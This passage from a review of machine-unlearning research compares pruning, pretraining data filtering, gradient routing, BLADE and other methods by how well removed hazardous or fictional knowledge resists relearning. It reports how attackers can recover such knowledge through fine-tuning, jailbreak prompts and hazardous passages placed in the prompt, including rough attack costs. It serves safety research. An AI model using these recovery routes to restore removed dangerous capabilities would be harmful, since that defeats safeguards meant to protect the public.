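Distance was a much poorer guide in language models. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, argue that lasting removal should change weights that matter for the forget set and spare those that matter for the retain set. For the weight $W_{ij}$ from input $j$ to output $i$, they define its importance to the forget set as

$$\mathcal{F}_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^f}{x_j^r+\epsilon},$$

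where $x_j^f$ and $x_j^r$ measure how active input $j$ is on the forget and retain sets, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Swapping the two activities gives $\mathcal{R}_{ij}$, the importance to the retain set. If $D$ holds the squared changes that unlearning made to the weights, their predictor is

$$\text{FRAG}=\cos(\mathcal{F},D)-\cos(\mathcal{R},D).$$

Each cosine is high when the largest changes fall on the most important weights. Across 30 unlearned models, the rank correlation with the amount recovered through relearning was −0.78 for FRAG and −0.36 for distance, where −1 would be a perfect ranking. Chen and colleagues had also designed a pruning method around the same principle, which could have favoured their predictor. Without the models from that method, the correlations were −0.74 for FRAG and −0.10 for distance.

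The pruning method, FRP, zeroes weights that are highly important for the forget set, and a penalty can protect those that matter for the retain set. The table gives results for a Llama model with a billion weights that had learned about TOFU's fictional authors. The scores measure how much of the forgotten answers researchers could still extract before and after relearning. The retraining data mixed examples from the forget and retain sets.

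| Model | Distance moved | Before relearning | After relearning | Usefulness before relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never taught | – | 0.064 | 0.071 | 0.596 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.875 | 0.086 | 0.401 | 0.199 |
| NPO | 0.748 | 0.126 | 0.331 | 0.487 |
| RMU | 0.769 | 0.105 | 0.742 | 0.561 |
| Selective Pruning | 120.6 | 0.124 | 0.237 | 0.486 |
| FRP, no penalty | 111.5 | 0.055 | 0.104 | 0.384 |
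| FRP, with penalty | 81.4 | 0.099 | 0.201 | 0.494 |

The never-taught model barely changed, so most of the recovery in the others came from what they had kept. FRP with the penalty moved the weights less than Selective Pruning, an older method, and ended with a lower score at about the same usefulness. This comparison is modest evidence because relearning raised the two scores by similar amounts, 0.102 and 0.113. In a model three times as large, the increases were 0.102 and 0.257, though FRP also left that model slightly less useful. FRAG also provides little evidence about which of the methods that change nearly all the weights, such as NPO and RMU, will last longer.

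Chen and colleagues explain why it matters which weights unlearning changes. Training leaves a weight unchanged when its input is zero, so if input $j$ is zero throughout the retain set, training on that set cannot undo any change that unlearning made to $W_{ij}$. Removal can therefore last even if other weights still store the removed behaviour. This protection weakens when the attacker also has examples from the forget set, because they activate those inputs again. Xiao and colleagues likewise made removal last longer by steering it towards minor components, which retraining changes slowly.

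Pruning also reduced general performance in a larger model with real hazardous knowledge. In Qwen2.5-14B, FRP lowered accuracy on the cyberattack questions from 58.3% to 42.9%, which is still well above guessing, and training on the retain set did not raise it again. The model's MMLU score fell from 78.8% to 66.8%.

### Never learning the material

A model cannot keep a trace of material it never saw. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. The models trained without that text serve as a control that was never taught the material, which researchers usually lack when they study pretrained knowledge.

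Their filter first uses a keyword search to flag any document that contains at least two terms from a list drawn from papers on the subject. A small classifier then selects which flagged documents to remove. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power that training required. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining text. Neither version noticeably reduced the models' general abilities.

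O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on biothreat-related text for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this far better than models with safeguards added after pretraining, which in earlier studies had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Before this fine-tuning, the filtered models performed at chance on some tests. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the standard biology questions, so comparisons with chance need care. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also tested the models without showing them the options.

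Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text is a better test for a surviving trace. It did not improve the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, which scrambles a trained model's internal representations of harmful text. The Wikipedia text was the same in both cases, so the knowledge that returned after circuit breaking must have come mostly from the model.

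Filtering has to happen before pretraining, so using it to remove something from an existing model means training a new one. Someone who already has the right data can also run 10,000 steps fairly easily, since each attack took about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be the main obstacle, because the benchmark's datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make.

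A filtered model can also use hazardous information in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer to a question, the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with such passages.

Filtering seems to work less well for dispositions. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained on text with toxic and harmful content removed, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered text. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small part of the training data, but not for tendencies such as toxicity, which require no precise knowledge. This is another reason to suspect that a disposition that returns quickly may have been learned anew.

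### Storing the material where it can be deleted

If distributed storage makes removal difficult, developers could try to prevent that kind of storage during pretraining. Gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, blocks part of the gradient so that text on a chosen topic mainly changes weights set aside for that topic. After training, developers delete those weights.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a successor called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). The original method blocks gradients as they pass through the activations of some layers. SGTM instead blocks updates to the weights, which confines the topic better and damages other knowledge less.

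Researchers tested SGTM by removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. They compared it with one filter that removed only biology articles and another that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. At the same level of general knowledge, the SGTM model predicted biology text worse than either filtered model. SGTM was also more robust to labelling errors. One possible reason is that unlabelled biology text uses the weights already set aside for biology, and much of the learning from that text therefore happens in those weights.

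Poor predictions about biology immediately after the deletion don't show that the knowledge is gone, because gradient ascent can also worsen predictions without necessarily removing the knowledge. If all the biology was confined to the deleted part of the model, the model should relearn it no faster than one trained on perfectly filtered text. As with filtering, the developer has to choose the topic and label examples before pretraining, but can then keep a second version of the model with the biology intact.

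ECT has no clear counterpart to any of these four approaches. Doctors cannot record a patient's behaviour and use it to rebuild the brain without one memory. They also cannot change the strength of every synapse by a chosen amount, raise the patient again without an experience, or decide in advance which cells will store a memory.

### Recent methods under retraining

Some newer methods still change a model without removing what lies underneath. Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, train a model to become uncertain about the forget set. If $H(p_t)$ is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the prediction at token $t$ and $V$ is the number of possible tokens, the forget loss averages

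$$\max\big(0,\;\tau\log V-H(p_t)\big)$$

over $N$ tokens. They set $\tau$ to 0.7, so training stops pushing on a token once its uncertainty reaches 70% of the maximum. Between these steps, further training repairs any damage to the retain set.

With BLADE, two standard jailbreak prompts recovered forgotten answers on TOFU in less than 3% of cases. But after one pass of training on the forget set, BLADE's overall score, which combines forgetting with general usefulness, fell by 69% on average, enough to reduce a score of 0.80 to about 0.25. The score of PDU, a competing method, fell by 61%.

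This test does not show how much of the old knowledge BLADE had left in place. The retraining data contained the forgotten answers, so a model that had never been taught them would also have learned some of them. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues did not test such a model as a control, and they ran the test only once for each setting. BLADE's design provides better evidence. It puts all its changes in LoRA adapters, so switching them off restores the original model. BLADE is therefore a clear case of a small, recent change hiding an intact store. But the original weights are slow only because the developer froze them, not because of how they learn.

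*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports more durable removal with a method called JensUn. An attacker who retrained the model on part of the forget set recovered little of the rest. Rounding the weights to 8 or 4 bits recovered nothing. A competing method designed to resist relearning rose to 58% accuracy after training on harmless data. JensUn's result is promising, but, as with the reworded forget set, retraining on other data might still recover what was removed.

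Even a comparison with a never-taught model can give conflicting results. *UNO* (2025) compares unlearned image generators with ones retrained without the forgotten class, after 50 updates of relearning. Every unlearned generator produced less of the forgotten class than the retrained one on handwritten digits, but more on celebrity faces. The digit result does not prove erasure, because relearning can be slow even when the memory survives, as it can after extinction.

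### Trace or distance

Moving a network's weights far from their original values cannot by itself make removal last. Suppose a developer reorders the units within each hidden layer of an unlearned network and moves their connections with them. Most of the weights now differ greatly from the originals, but the network computes the same outputs. Gradient descent also trains it in the same way, so it relearns at the same speed. Distance can predict resistance to relearning only because large changes often disrupt stored knowledge or make it harder to restore through retraining.

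Three of the results above favour a surviving trace, because they compare unlearned models with never-taught ones under the same training:

- The bilingual model relearned Korean faster than the control even though their outputs matched.
- The image classifiers recovered forgotten labels from the retain set alone, while the retrained classifier did not.
- Wikipedia text revived hazardous knowledge after circuit breaking but not after filtering.

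Distance may help predict how strongly each model recovers, but it does not explain where the missing information came from.

The remedies' success is harder to interpret. A student that starts from random weights lacks the old trace, but it is also far from the old weights. Adding noise both damages the trace and increases that distance. Neither experiment varied one while holding the other fixed, so either could explain the resistance that followed. Filtering shows how a model behaves without the trace, but not whether another method has removed it.

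Researchers could learn more by trying other cues on the models that resist relearning. If changing the language or editing the weights brought the material back, the trace would have survived and the remedy would have blocked only one route to it. Rounding the weights would not be a sufficient test on its own. In Siddiqui and colleagues' classifiers, it did not revive the forgotten pictures even after unlearning with SCRUB, but training on the retain set restored almost all of them.
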